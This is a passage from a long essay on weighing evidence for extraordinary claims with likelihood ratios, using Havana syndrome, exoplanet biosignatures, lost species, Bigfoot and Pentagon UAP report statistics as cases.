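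*Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* (Crawford, 2024), a report by a Republican congressman, accused the 2023 assessment of lacking analytic integrity. On 8 December 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026), which Crawford now chairs, published a second report. It accuses the CIA and a group of NIH researchers of undermining doctors who had found brain injuries, promoting the study that found none, and then trying to cover this up. Bhattacharya has opened an inquiry into the research NIH did between 2018 and 2022.

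The committee did not decide what caused the incidents. If its allegations hold up, the likelihood ratio of the NIH scans moves towards 1, which removes most of their weight as evidence against an attack but adds no evidence for one. The agencies' failure to link anyone to an incident would also count for less, because Gabbard's office says that they limited their own search. A CIA cover-up would not show that a weapon existed, because an agency that had dismissed its own sick staff would have reasons to protect its judgement either way.

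Reporting conditions have changed again. In July 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had paid nearly $3 million to affected personnel, and it renamed its investigators the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team, according to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026). The government now offers compensation, and the investigating office's name suggests a cause, so an officer with unexplained dizziness has more reason to report it. Reports may well rise in 2027, but a rise would be weak evidence of more attacks.

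### When the background rate is uncertain

Suppose a reporting office receives an average of 100 mistaken reports a year and knows that average exactly. This year it receives 130. If the reports are independent, the yearly count has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. The surplus of 30 is therefore three standard deviations (3 sigma), and a surplus at least that large would occur by chance in about one year in 440.

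Now suppose that the office knows the background only to within 30%, so that the true figure could easily be 70 or 130. The two kinds of uncertainty combine like this:

surplus in sigmas = (observed − expected)/√(expected + (error in expected)²)

With an error of 30, the denominator is √(100 + 900), or 31.6, and the same surplus is 0.95 sigma. A surplus that large turns up by chance about one year in six, so it is barely worth mentioning. To reach 3 sigma again, the office would need 195 reports.

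Collecting more reports does not help. The table shows a surplus of 30% over two different backgrounds.

| How well the background is known | 130 reports, 100 expected | 13,000 reports, 10,000 expected |
|---|---|---|
| exactly | 3.0 sigma | 30 sigma |
| to within 10% | 2.1 sigma | 3.0 sigma |
| to within 30% | 0.95 sigma | 1.0 sigma |

In the last row, a hundred times as many reports hardly change the result. As reports accumulate, the random variation shrinks relative to the total, but the uncertainty about the background grows in proportion to the total. Drug regulators have the same problem when they compare reported side effects with the number they expect. For Havana syndrome, the uncertainty is far greater than 30%. Nobody could have predicted to within a factor of five how many of three million people would write in after Austin's letter, so 1,000 reports cannot count as a surplus.

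### Searching for life with two unknown rates

In *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) examines how a completely unknown background affects a survey of planets around other stars. A telescope looks for a biosignature, a sign of life such as oxygen in the atmosphere, and labels each planet positive or negative. The planets correspond to witnesses, and the positive labels to reports.

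Kipping makes the telescope perfect, so that it never misses a biosignature or imagines one. A positive can still come from life or from some lifeless process that produces the same gas. Let f be the share of planets where life produces the signal, and C the chance that a lifeless process produces it. A planet comes out negative only if neither happens, which has probability (1 − f)(1 − C). The chance of a positive is therefore

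1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

The two quantities enter this formula in the same way, so a survey in which every planet is positive could mean that either life or some unknown chemistry is everywhere.

Next, Kipping compares the hypothesis that f is zero with the hypothesis that f is somewhere between 0 and 1. He assumes no knowledge of either rate, so he gives every value of f and of C equal weight. The Bayes factor in favour of life then has a simple form. If all N planets are positive, it is

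1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(N + 1)

This sum grows very slowly. It is 3.9 for 25 planets, about as many as NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory would survey. Kipping requires a factor of 10 for strong evidence, and the sum does not reach that until there are 12,366 planets, every one of which has to be positive.

The evidence for life grows slowly because the hypothesis that life exists has only a small advantage in explaining the positives. Thousands of planets in a row are likely to be positive only if the chance of a negative is tiny. Without life, that requires C to be very close to 1, whereas with life f can be close to 1 instead, or both can be fairly close. Ruling life out is much easier, since nine negatives in a row are strong evidence that f is zero.

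When some planets test negative, the positives can even count against life. Kipping applies his formula to a real search for Dyson spheres, which are hypothetical structures that a civilisation might build around a star to collect its energy. Of about 320,000 objects, some 11,000 at first looked roughly like Dyson spheres. Under his formula, those 11,000 positives are about 29 times as probable if there are no Dyson spheres as if there are some. The astronomers who ran the search came to much the same conclusion by checking the candidates, and cut the list to seven. But his alternative hypothesis gives most of its weight to Dyson spheres being common, so the calculation is very little evidence against the claim that three or four exist.

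The problem comes from assuming that C could be anything up to 100%. Ruling out only the highest values makes a big difference.

| What astronomers know about the false-positive rate | Planets needed, if all are positive |
|---|---|
| exactly 50% | 5 |
| somewhere up to 90% | 14 |
| somewhere up to 99% | 83 |
| somewhere up to 99.9% | 461 |
| somewhere up to 99.99% | 2,165 |
| somewhere up to 100% | 12,366 |

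With two other priors meant to express ignorance, including the Jeffreys prior, the last figure rises to tens of trillions. Kipping thinks nobody could defend a limit of 99.9% over one of 99.99%, so he prefers to set no limit. Setting no limit is probably too pessimistic, because chemists know enough to doubt that lifeless processes put a given gas on more than 90% of rocky planets. A 90% limit cuts the number of planets required from 12,366 to 14. Kipping's result still applies to someone who knows nothing about the background.

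### Three ways out

Searra Foote and colleagues (2023), in *False Positives and the Challenge of Testing the Alien Hypothesis*, proposed two ways around this problem. One is to have a strong prior that life exists where the signal comes from. The other is to find a signal that only life can produce.

Kipping rejects using a strong prior because experimenters who start with one learn little from the data and tend to find what they expected. This objection is fair if the prior is only a hunch. But if the prior comes from separate evidence, such as a theory of how life starts that has passed laboratory tests, using it is no worse than estimating the chance of rain from June rainfall figures before looking at the umbrella.

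Gases proposed as signs of life have often turned out to have other possible sources. Astronomers once regarded oxygen as a good sign, but chemists have since found at least three ways to produce plenty of it without life. Phosphine, a gas that one team reported in the clouds of Venus, had no known non-biological source on rocky planets when researchers proposed it as a sign of life in 2020. Within a few years, other groups had suggested several, including volcanoes. Kipping accepts that some signals would be hard to explain without life, such as laser pulses that spell out π to 100 places, but the planned telescopes will look for more ambiguous signals.

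His own proposal is to split the planets into two groups, where life should be more common in one than in the other but lifeless processes are equally common in both. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible pairs of results are strong evidence for life, generally those in which one group has many more positives than the other. If all 12 planets in one group were positive and none in the other, the Bayes factor would be about 33,000. With a single group of this size, no result could be strong evidence for life. Once there are 76 planets, more than half of the possible results are strong evidence. These shares are not the chances of getting strong evidence, because some results are much more likely than others.

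The proposal depends on finding such groups. Astronomers learn nothing from the split if life is equally common in both, but anything that makes life more common, such as warmth or water, is likely to change the chemistry too. Kipping suggests comparing planets that are alone in the zone where water can stay liquid with planets that share it with a neighbour, since rocks might carry life between neighbours. Nobody yet knows how many such pairs are close enough to study. Because the arithmetic is symmetrical, someone who assumed that only the chemistry differed between the groups could also read the same counts as evidence of false positives.

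The lighthouse claim is easier to test, because an engineer can remove the lamp on 12 of 24 nights, chosen at random, without telling anyone which. Moonlight, torches and tall stories will be equally common on both sets of nights, but the lamp can only cause reports on the nights when it is there. If people report a light on all 12 nights with the lamp and on none of the others, Kipping's method gives a Bayes factor of about 430,000. That would raise the odds of the claim from 1:1,000,000 to about 1:2, provided that no prankster knows the schedule. A thousand reports gathered in the ordinary way could not raise the odds as much. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (Kipping and Wright, 2023) calls an experiment "impotent" if it would come out positive whether or not the claim is true, and a telephone line for reports of lights comes close to that.

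### Sightings of species thought extinct

Biologists face the same two unknown rates when people keep reporting an animal that may be extinct. In the simplest case, every sighting is reliable. If people saw a bird ten times in 50 years and never in the next 50, the chance of all ten sightings falling in the first half would be only 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, if the bird had still been there and just as easy to see. Most records also contain doubtful sightings, which continue after the reliable ones stop. Biologists who count all of these may never conclude that the animal is extinct, while discarding them all assumes that the later reports are false, which is what biologists are trying to find out.

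The ivory-billed woodpecker, a large bird of the swamp forests of the southern United States, has one of the most disputed sighting records. The last sighting that experts generally accept dates from 1944. People still report the bird, but the common and similar-looking pileated woodpecker lives in the same forests. *Uncertain Sightings and the Extinction of the Ivory-Billed Woodpecker* (Solow et al., 2012) presents a model in which genuine sightings occur at a steady rate until the species dies out, while mistaken ones occur at their own rate and continue after extinction. In the model, some sightings are certainly genuine, and the rest are a mixture of genuine and mistaken ones in unknown proportions.

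They applied the model to 39 certain and 29 uncertain sightings from 1897 to 2010. The Bayes factor was 4.03 in favour of extinction, which would raise a 50% probability of extinction to 80%. That is a modest result for a bird with no certain sighting in more than 60 years. The model also gave no firm date for the extinction, and its likeliest dates clustered around 1944, 1952 and 1988. It estimates the rate of mistakes from the same record that it uses to test for extinction, so a run of late sightings could mean surviving birds or a high rate of mistakes.

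Two years later Solow and a colleague, Andrew Beet, revised the model. In the original record all the uncertain sightings came after the last certain one, which they thought was an artefact, so they allowed the two kinds to overlap. They tried one version in which a single process produces all the genuine sightings, certain or not, and another in which certain and uncertain sightings come from separate processes. Only the second favoured extinction, so the conclusion depends on how people came to classify the sightings.

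A different method avoids doubtful sightings. In 2012 Nicholas Gotelli and colleagues used only the dates of 239 museum specimens, the last from 1932, and estimated a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the bird still existed in 2011. But the number of specimens also depends on how many collectors are out shooting, which is the third factor in the formula for reports. Collecting became less popular over the same decades, so this factor may have fallen while the birds survived. The US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed in 2021 to declare the woodpecker extinct. In October 2023 it did so for 21 other species but left the woodpecker on the endangered list for further study. By then a team in Louisiana had published trail-camera pictures and drone videos that it believed showed ivory-bills, but other ornithologists found the images too blurred to settle the question.

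The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a striped, dog-like marsupial, and the last known one died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. *Resolving when (and where) the Thylacine went extinct* (Brook and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,237 reports from Tasmania since 1910 and estimated the probability that each was genuine from its quality. The best records alone, such as kills, captures and sightings by trappers, suggested that the species died out between the 1940s and the 1970s. The whole set, with its uncertainties included, suggested the late 1980s to the early 2000s, with a small chance that a few animals survive in the remote south-west.

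That late date shows how much a large number of weak reports can affect a calculation. If 500 reports from recent decades each had an independent 1% chance of being genuine, the probability that at least one was genuine would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the animal's survival would be almost certain. But the chances are not independent, because if the last thylacine died in 1950, every later report is wrong, however many there are.

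In 2018, Colin Carlson and colleagues had estimated a much earlier extinction date for the thylacine by treating true and false sightings as separate processes, much as Solow did. Their most likely date was 1940, and even their most optimistic model put it no later than 1956. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the thylacine as extinct.

Scheffers and colleagues (2011), in *The World's Rediscovered Species*, counted at least 351 species that biologists had thought lost or extinct and then found again over a 122-year period. A claim that a lost animal survives therefore deserves a far higher prior than the claim about the lighthouse lamp. However, most of the rediscovered species were small or lived in places few biologists visit, whereas hundreds of people have looked for the thylacine.

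### Bigfoot and black bears

Researchers can measure part of the background for reports of Bigfoot, or Sasquatch, the supposed giant ape of North America. The black bear is a large, dark animal that sometimes stands on its hind legs. In *Bigfoot: If it's there, could it be a bear?*, the data scientist Floe Foxon (2024) compared the number of Bigfoot reports in each US state and Canadian province with the number of black bears, adjusting for human population and area. Each additional 1,000 bears was associated with about 4% more reports.

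In 2006 there was roughly one report for every 5,000 bears. If people mistook one bear in 5,000 for an ape each year, that would produce about this many reports, even if nearly everyone who met a bear recognised it. Thousands of witnesses could therefore all have mistaken a bear for an ape, though people often argue otherwise.

The correlation does not rule out an unknown ape, which might like the same forests as bears and so be most common where they are. In 2009 a group of biologists used Bigfoot sightings to map the animal's likely range in western North America, and the map closely resembled the black bear's. That resemblance is expected under both hypotheses, so it changes the odds only a little. Some reports come from states where black bears do not breed, but Foxon points out that people can also mistake other animals, and other people, for Bigfoot. To separate the two hypotheses,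 researchers would need to find a place with plenty of bears and hikers where even believers agree that no ape could live, such as an island. If people reported Bigfoot there at the usual rate, bears would be enough to explain the reports elsewhere.

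## What do cases that stay unresolved show?

Most Bigfoot reports may be sightings of black bears, but believers in an extraordinary claim usually base it on the smaller number of unresolved cases. These are reports that investigators examined but could not explain, often for lack of data. Project Blue Book, the US Air Force's investigation of UFO reports, ended in 1969 with 701 of its 12,618 reports (5.6%) unidentified. People who think alien craft visit the Earth often point out that only one of the 701 has to be a real alien craft.

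Some reports stay unexplained because investigators know too little about them, as when one pilot sees a light for four seconds. Others stay unexplained even though investigators know a good deal, because nothing they can think of fits. The second kind deserves far more attention, so it matters how many there are of each.

### What AARO counts

The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) has investigated UAP reports for the Pentagon since 2022. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, released in July 2026 according to DefenseScoop (2026), covers 319 reports the office received between June 2024 and May 2025.

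| What AARO did with the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| resolved it, always with an ordinary cause | 114 | 36% |
| recommended closing it as a satellite flare | 3 | 1% |
| archived it for lack of data | 191 | 60% |
| judged it worth further analysis | 9 | 3% |

Two reports are missing from this list, probably because AARO twice merged accounts of the same event. The resolved cases were mostly balloons, birds, satellites, aircraft and drones, with one rocket launch and one person in a jet pack. Counting earlier years, AARO held 1,870 reports at the end of May 2025.

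AARO keeps the 191 reports in its "active archive". It puts a report there when the data are too poor to show whether the object did anything beyond what nature or known technology can do. AARO still uses these reports to study trends, and it reopens a case if better data turn up.

An unresolved case isn't necessarily strange. In 2022 an American drone in the Middle East filmed what looked like a metal sphere. AARO (2023) told Congress that the object had shown no puzzling abilities and posed no apparent threat to aircraft. The office still archived the case as unresolved because the recording did not establish what the object was.

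### How 238 cases became satellite flares

In the same year AARO also resolved 256 cases from earlier periods, bringing the total to 370. Analysts closed 238 of these with one new tool, three-dimensional modelling software that tests whether a pilot saw a satellite flare.

A satellite flares when its surfaces reflect sunlight towards an observer. From a cockpit, a flare can look like an intense orb, many times brighter than the surrounding stars, and can last from a fraction of a second to several minutes. Astronomers can calculate the Sun's position at any minute, and the orbits of most satellites are public. An analyst can therefore model the positions of the aircraft, the satellite and the Sun, and check whether reflected light would have reached the cockpit from the direction the pilot described.

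AARO attributed 44 of the year's new reports to flares, so the other 194 flare cases were apparently older. Anyone who had counted those 194 as evidence of something extraordinary before the tool arrived would have been counting cases that AARO lacked the software to explain.

### What an archived case is worth

About 60% of the year's new reports were archived. Suppose that reports of extraordinary events would be archived equally often, since a distant light that shines for a few seconds leaves poor data whatever it is. The likelihood ratio of archiving is then 60% over 60%, or 1, so even a thousand archived cases would not change the odds. If the harbour office archives the walker's report for lack of data, the odds of the lighthouse claim stay at 1 to 100,000, where her report had put them.

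Extraordinary events might end up in the archive at a different rate from ordinary ones. Visitors who avoid cameras would leave poorer data than balloons do, while a craft that hovered over a warship would leave better data, because the crew would point every sensor at it. The difference matters a great deal if someone multiplies it across a thousand reports. That number is realistic, since the archive already held more than 900 reports when Vergun described AARO's previous annual report in *DOD Examining Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*.

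If 63% of extraordinary events ended in the archive, each archived case would have a ratio of 1.05, and a thousand independent cases would multiply the odds by about 10²¹. If the figure were 57%, the ratio would be 0.95, and a thousand cases would divide the odds by about 10²². Nobody knows the figure to within three percentage points, or whether it is above or below 60%. All thousand multiplications also use the same guess, so any error in it is repeated in each one. The sensible ratio for the whole archive is therefore close to 1. It is closer still if, as most believers accept, most reports would have ordinary causes even in a world with alien visitors.

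As early as its *FY23 Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2023), AARO said that most UAP remained unidentified because of gaps in sensor data. In September 2023, an independent team that NASA had appointed in 2022 also blamed poor data, citing badly calibrated sensors and a lack of baseline records of how ordinary objects appear on the same instruments. The team found no evidence that UAP were extraterrestrial.

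At one of the team's public meetings, AARO's director showed an infrared video of three unidentified objects over a military range. AARO had worked out that they were airliners by comparing the video with commercial flight data, according to DVIDS's *Western U.S. Objects* (2023).

### How many puzzles would ordinary causes leave?

The nine cases that AARO sent to scientists and intelligence agencies need a different calculation, because analysts had enough information to find them interesting. The annual report does not describe them. Some may matter more for security than for science. One report that AARO is still investigating came from Navy units off Virginia, who described about 100 objects in the air and two craft on the water, probably uncrewed. Drones would not require new physics to explain, whoever sent them.

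Nine unexplained cases are evidence of something extraordinary only if ordinary causes would usually leave fewer. AARO had enough data to analyze 126 reports, of which it resolved 114, nearly resolved 3 and left 9 unexplained. If 1 in 14 such reports with ordinary causes stays unexplained after a first look, AARO should have expected nine. If the rate is 1 in 100, it should have expected one or two, and the chance of nine or more would be well under one in 100,000. Nobody has measured this rate, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the nine cases are unusual.

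The Air Force's experience gives a rough idea of that rate. The Air Technical Intelligence Center's *Project Blue Book Special Report No. 14* (1955) gives its analysts' conclusions on 854 reports from 1953 and 1954. They lacked enough information to judge 17% and could not explain another 9%, so about 11% of the reports with enough information stayed unexplained. That share was about 3% in the first four months of 1955, when a special squadron began to visit witnesses quickly. Applied to AARO's 126 reports, those rates give between 4 and 14 unexplained reports, and nine is in the middle of that range.

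Believers can fairly object that some of the Air Force's unexplained cases may also have been alien craft, so those cases can't reliably show how often sightings with ordinary causes go unexplained. Measuring that rate properly would require flying balloons, drones and aircraft past military sensors without telling AARO's analysts, then counting how many the analysts failed to explain.

### "Orbs launching orbs"

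The Pentagon calls one puzzling case outside the annual report "among the most compelling" of its reports, according to ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026). Over two days in October 2023, six federal agents working in three pairs saw orange orbs appear around dusk near a sensitive site in the western United States. Each orange orb lasted a second or two, released two to four smaller red ones and vanished. Nobody took a photograph or a video.

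In a June 2026 memo, AARO (2026) compared the agents' accounts with flight logs and radar data. Military aircraft had been dropping infrared flares in the area during an exercise, and the positions and times of the flares matched about 60% of what the agents described. The agents, who knew what military flares look like, had said that what they saw looked different. AARO replied that infrared flares look different from standard illumination flares.

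The remaining 40% is harder to explain. No known aircraft was in the agents' estimated line of sight at those times, and one red orb reportedly hung over a ridge for several hours, which no flare can do. AARO ruled out aircraft exhaust and thought drones, natural phenomena and foreign spying unlikely. Secret American technology seemed plausible, but the records did not show whether any was present. AARO was left with a preliminary hypothesis of "unrecognized technology" for up to 40% of the activity, which it said rested only on testimony and the elimination of other explanations.

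Ruling out explanations is reliable only if each step is sound. The line of sight came from the agents' estimates, made in poor light without measured distances, so a modest error in direction could make investigators miss an aircraft that was there. AARO also counted the consistency of the six accounts in their favour, but colleagues who spend two days watching the same sky will describe it in similar words whatever they saw.

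If flares accounted for 60% of what six experienced observers found inexplicable, an ordinary cause for the other 40% is more likely than it was before anyone checked the flight logs. The orb over the ridge still needs its own explanation. AARO thought a star or planet was more plausible for the orb than for the other sightings in the case, but still unlikely.

### Better reports, more unknowns

Believers can make a stronger argument from the quality of unresolved reports than from their number. If the unidentified objects were only ordinary things seen badly, good reports should go unresolved less often than bad ones. In the largest early study, good reports went unresolved more often.

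The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio, did that study for the Air Force, which published it as *Special Report No. 14*. Analysts coded about 4,000 reports from 1947 to 1952 on punched cards. They rated each observer and report for reliability, then tried to identify the object as a balloon, an aircraft, something astronomical and so on. They marked the cases they could not identify as either "unknown" or "insufficient information". NOUFORS's *UFO studies research papers & books*, on a website for UFO researchers, gives the results for the 3,201 sightings in the final count. The last column here adds together the "unknown" and "insufficient information" cases.

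| Rating of the report | Sightings | Unknown | Insufficient information | Not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 308 | 35.1% | 3.9% | 39.0% |
| good | 1,070 | 26.4% | 3.1% | 29.4% |
| doubtful | 1,298 | 15.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| poor | 525 | 18.3% | 19.6% | 37.9% |

An excellent report was almost twice as likely as a poor one to end as an unknown. The Air Force still concluded that it was "highly improbable" that any of the objects were beyond present-day science. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, some researchers criticised this conclusion.

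Part of the difference comes from the use of two labels for reports the analysts could not identify. They could label a poor report "insufficient information", but could seldom do so with an excellent one. When both labels are counted, the analysts failed to identify 39.0% of the excellent reports and 37.9% of the poor ones. This removes the rising trend but still gives believers some support, because a sceptic would expect excellent reports to be much easier to identify.

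The way people explain reports may account for that. Suppose a child tells the harbour office that the light in the tower was blue and moved from side to side. The clerk decides that the child saw the moon on the glass and got the details wrong. If a retired coastguard gives the same account, the clerk hesitates to assume he was mistaken, and so can no longer explain the light as the moon. The more an analyst trusts a witness, the fewer details the analyst can discard, so more reports from trusted witnesses will stay unexplained even if those witnesses make the same mistakes as everyone else. The ratings measured how credible the observer and the report seemed, but not whether the report contained details, such as an exact position, that would help to identify the object. The Air Force admitted that the data seldom included reliable measurements.

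The share of unknowns also fell quickly when investigation improved, from 21.5% in the Battelle sample to 9% in 1953 and 1954 and 3% in the first months of 1955. Better investigation should produce such a fall if the unknowns were ordinary objects, whereas it should have made real craft clearer.

However, the investigators may also have wanted fewer unknowns. In 1953 a scientific panel convened by the CIA recommended a policy of "debunking" to strip the subject of its mystery. The government released the panel's papers in 2026, and *War.gov/UFO* (flarkey, 2026) lists them on Metabunk, a forum whose members try to explain such cases. An analyst under that pressure would also produce falling numbers of unknowns. The 3% is only about four cases out of 131, so it could easily have been twice as high by chance.

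### Are solved cases a fair guide to unsolved ones?

Sceptics often argue that the unsolved cases probably have ordinary causes, since every solved case did. Believers reply that the unsolved cases are different. According to NOUFORS, a statistical comparison in the Battelle study gave a less than 1% chance that the unknowns were just knowns the analysts had missed.

Solved and unsolved cases can differ even when neither group contains anything extraordinary. Suppose the harbour office gets 100 reports of a lit lamp, though the lamp never lit. Moonlight caused 60 of the reports and boys with torches caused 40. An almanac shows where the moon was, so the clerk solves 50 of the moonlight cases. Boys leave no records, so he solves only the 4 cases where somebody caught them. Moonlight then accounts for 93% of the solved cases and 22% of the unsolved ones. Luck alone would produce a difference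 this large less than once in a billion times.

AARO's cases have the same bias, because aircraft and satellites leave records and most other things do not. The blogger dynomight points out in *I still think it's very unlikely we're observing alien aircraft* that in 2022 investigators attributed only 6 of 510 reports to clutter such as birds and plastic bags. Nobody tracks plastic bags, so clutter must also have caused some of the unexplained reports. Before AARO had its flare tool, its unsolved cases would similarly have contained far more bright lights at high altitude than its solved ones.

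The bias also weakens the sceptic's argument. Applying the rule of three to AARO's 370 resolved cases, all of them ordinary, does not show that fewer than 0.8% of all cases are extraordinary. AARO resolves a case by matching it to something it knows, and it has no catalogue of alien craft to match against, so an extraordinary object would stay unresolved. We should therefore expect every resolved case to be ordinary whether or not some of the other reports are extraordinary, which makes the likelihood ratio of this evidence close to 1.

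Some of the solutions may also be wrong. In one case The Debrief, a news site that covers UAP, doubted that four escaped balloons would have kept a diamond formation, as the objects on a pilot's radar seemed to do. AARO had only moderate confidence in its explanation. If a few cases were resolved wrongly, one of them could be extraordinary.

A fairer sample would consist of cases that looked strange and then received better data for reasons unrelated to their cause. A program that models satellites can only find satellites, but reconstructing an object's path from a video can show that it did something impossible as easily as that it did not. AARO (2024) did this for a well-known infrared video from Puerto Rico in which objects seem to fade in and out. It found that they moved in a straight line at about 3.6 metres a second, which matched the wind speed that day. AARO attributed the fading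 to the objects and their background briefly giving off similar heat. Several such results in a row are evidence about the cases that remain unresolved, and they would be better evidence if AARO published every reconstruction it tried, including those that failed.

### The 2026 files

In February 2026 President Donald Trump announced that he would direct federal agencies to release their files on UFOs and extraterrestrial life. The Pentagon published the first batch on 8 May, with more than 160 records according to OPB's *UFO files spanning decades are released by Defense Department* (2026), and had released seven more by 20 November. The eighth batch has 40 documents and three videos. It includes a video of an object near a Navy ship in the Middle East and a CIA evaluation from 1952, when 250 reports came in during July alone, according to Richardson (2026), in *Pentagon releases eighth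 batch of declassified UFO files*. Anderson (2026), in *Pentagon UAP files part 8*, notes that none of the eight releases proves that alien craft have visited.

The files are not a fair sample of reports. The Pentagon said that the first batch consisted of unresolved cases, according to WCBM's *Newly declassified UFO files reveal unexplained encounters*, so the lack of ordinary explanations in those files reflects how the Pentagon chose them. Many of the 51 videos in the second release lack a documented chain of custody, CBS News reported, so nobody can show who held them between the camera and the archive. The third release included vivid pictures and videos of orbs over the western United States, but the FBI made them from the witnesses' statements, so they add nothing to the testimony.

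The third release also included a case near Colorado Springs in 2022, in which five soldiers saw something like an "angular, non-symmetrical potato" above a mountain. An intelligence agency suggested, with low confidence, that sunlight reflected from snow had lit the underside of low clouds. The witnesses insisted that the sky was clear and blue, but according to the list on Metabunk, weather records show partly to mostly cloudy skies. This conflict is a reason for caution about cases that rest on memory alone.

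Finding no proof in the released files is evidence that the government isn't hiding any, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely officials would have been to release such proof. If hidden proof had an even chance of appearing in eight releases, its absence halves the odds that the government is hiding it. Someone who thinks officials would never release such a file will not change their mind, and can point to the pages that censors blacked out.

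### The evidence that never arrives

Dynomight mainly argues that if alien craft were here, there would be better evidence of them, and calls the missing evidence "billions of guns that failed to smoke". Before weighing the sightings, the blogger finds it fairly likely that alien craft could be here, and concedes that some sightings recorded by several instruments or crews at once have no clear explanation. But the videos are always grainy and the objects are always distant. No craft has flown close enough to an airliner for hundreds of passengers to film it, and no local government has captured one and posted photographs. Rumours of recovered craft come from people who heard about them secondhand.

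AARO's annual report includes some accounts from near sensitive sites that described objects that seemed to outperform any known technology. None of those accounts came with technical data.

The absence of conclusive evidence also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose all 701 of Blue Book's unidentified cases were visits, and each had a 1% chance of leaving something conclusive, such as a piece of the craft. The chance that none did is 0.99⁷⁰¹, or about 1 in 1,150. If there were no visitors, the absence of such evidence would be practically certain, so it divides the odds of this version of the claim by about 1,150. If each visit had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving something conclusive, the absence would roughly halve the odds.

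This calculation treats the visits as separate chances. Defenders of the claim deny this, because visitors who wanted to stay hidden would take care every time. One reply to dynomight suggested that the craft might use camouflage to look blurry and distant.

If visitors evade detection, that would explain the missing evidence, but it also makes the claim more specific, which lowers its prior. After a camera has recorded the lighthouse lamp staying dark for 1,000 nights, for example, a believer may answer that it lights only when nobody is filming. Nobody would have expected that of a self-lighting lamp before the camera went up. If there was one chance in 100 that such a lamp would behave this way, this version of the claim began at odds of 1 to 100 million, and the film doesn't change those odds.

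Assuming evasiveness probably lowers the prior less for alien visitors than for a lamp, since a civilisation, unlike a lamp, might have reasons to hide. Vinding's and Hanson's sympathetic estimates divide the prior by between 3 and 10 for evasiveness, and Hanson's minimum prior already includes this reduction. Someone who sees hiding as one odd motive among many might divide it by 1,000. Whatever the figure, a believer has to apply the reduction once, and cannot start from the chance that visitors of any kind exist and later assume they are evasive without lowering it.

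The claim that visitors stay at the edge of what humans can record may also become less plausible as cameras improve. Dynomight compares it with Bigfoot, which people took more seriously before hikers carried phones. A creature that stayed just out of focus in the 1960s would have to hide much better today, yet still be glimpsed by people who don't take out their phones. Visitors would likewise need to adjust to each new sensor without hiding so well that sightings stopped.

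If alien craft are camouflaged to look exactly like distant balloons on a poor camera, their presence doesn't make a blurry video any more likely. Camouflage would explain the missing evidence, but the blurry videos would then no longer support the claim.

The third release includes a CIA history of the U-2, a spy plane that secretly crossed the Soviet Union at great height. The CIA had every reason to avoid leaving proof, but in 1960, within four years of the first flights over Soviet territory, the Soviets shot one down and captured its pilot. Visitors from another star might be far better at hiding than the CIA was, but that skill is an additional assumption in the claim and needs its own probability.

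## When does an anomaly support one particular explanation?

The nine reports that AARO sent to scientists and intelligence agencies had enough data to be interesting but no explanation. A case like that may be an anomaly, an observation that known explanations should cover but so far do not. An anomaly is better evidence than a blurry video because it counts against the known explanations. It supports every other explanation, including those nobody has thought of, though people who favor an extraordinary explanation often assume that all of the support goes to theirs.

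### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose the engineer at the lighthouse seals the tower, puts a camera in the lamp room and films the filament glowing for a minute. The table compares four hypotheses about the film. One is the catch-all, that the true explanation is one nobody has listed. The numbers are invented, but the lighthouse claim keeps its usual prior. Each weight, in billionths, is the hypothesis's prior times the chance of such a film if that hypothesis is true.

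| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of such a film | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reflections and other mistakes | 90% | 1 in 1 billion | 0.9 | 0.008% |
| a prankster | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 990 | 8.6% |
| something nobody has listed | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 87% |
| the lamp lights itself | 0.0001% | 1 in 2 | 500 | 4.4% |

The combined probability of the two ordinary explanations falls from 99.9% to under 9%. The lighthouse claim rises from one in a million to about 1 in 23, but most of the lost probability goes to the catch-all. The film was 50 times more probable under the claim than under the catch-all, but the claim started out 1,000 times less probable, so it is still 20 times less probable.

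Ruling out mistakes and pranksters leaves the odds between the two remaining hypotheses unchanged. The film changes those odds only if one hypothesis predicted it better than the other.

The 1 in 100 is the least reliable number in the table, because nobody can work out what an unlisted explanation would predict. If it were 1 in 10,000, the posterior would be 31% for the claim and 62% for the prankster.

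The correct explanation for an anomaly is sometimes missing from the list being considered. In 1967 radio astronomers in Cambridge found a source that pulsed very regularly, every 1.3 seconds, and jokingly labelled it LGM, for "little green men". It was a spinning neutron star, a kind of object that nobody had knowingly observed before.

Kipping and Wright calculated how unlikely an unknown natural process must be for an unexplained signal to favour aliens by a given margin. Suppose astronomers are certain that no known natural process produced the signal, so that only aliens and an unknown natural process remain. If u is the prior probability that an unknown natural process would be behind such a signal, the odds in favour of aliens are (1 − u)/u. For those odds to exceed 10 to 1, u must be below 1/11, or about 9.09%. Anyone who announces aliens because no known process fits is implicitly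 claiming that u is that small.

Past cases suggest that u is much larger. In *Life on the Edge*, Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025) describe three claims of life on Mars that failed to convince other scientists: canals, vegetation and traces of microbes in a meteorite. The Cambridge pulses are a fourth case, and none of the four has been confirmed as alien life. Laplace's rule then gives the next case a 1 in 6 chance of being alien life, which leaves 83% for everything else. The rule also tends to overestimate the probability of a claim with so few past cases.

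The threshold assumes that the signal itself can't distinguish aliens from unknown natural processes. A long radio message full of information could distinguish them, and Kipping and Wright think this may be the one kind of evidence for which u is already close to zero.

### Neptune and Vulcan

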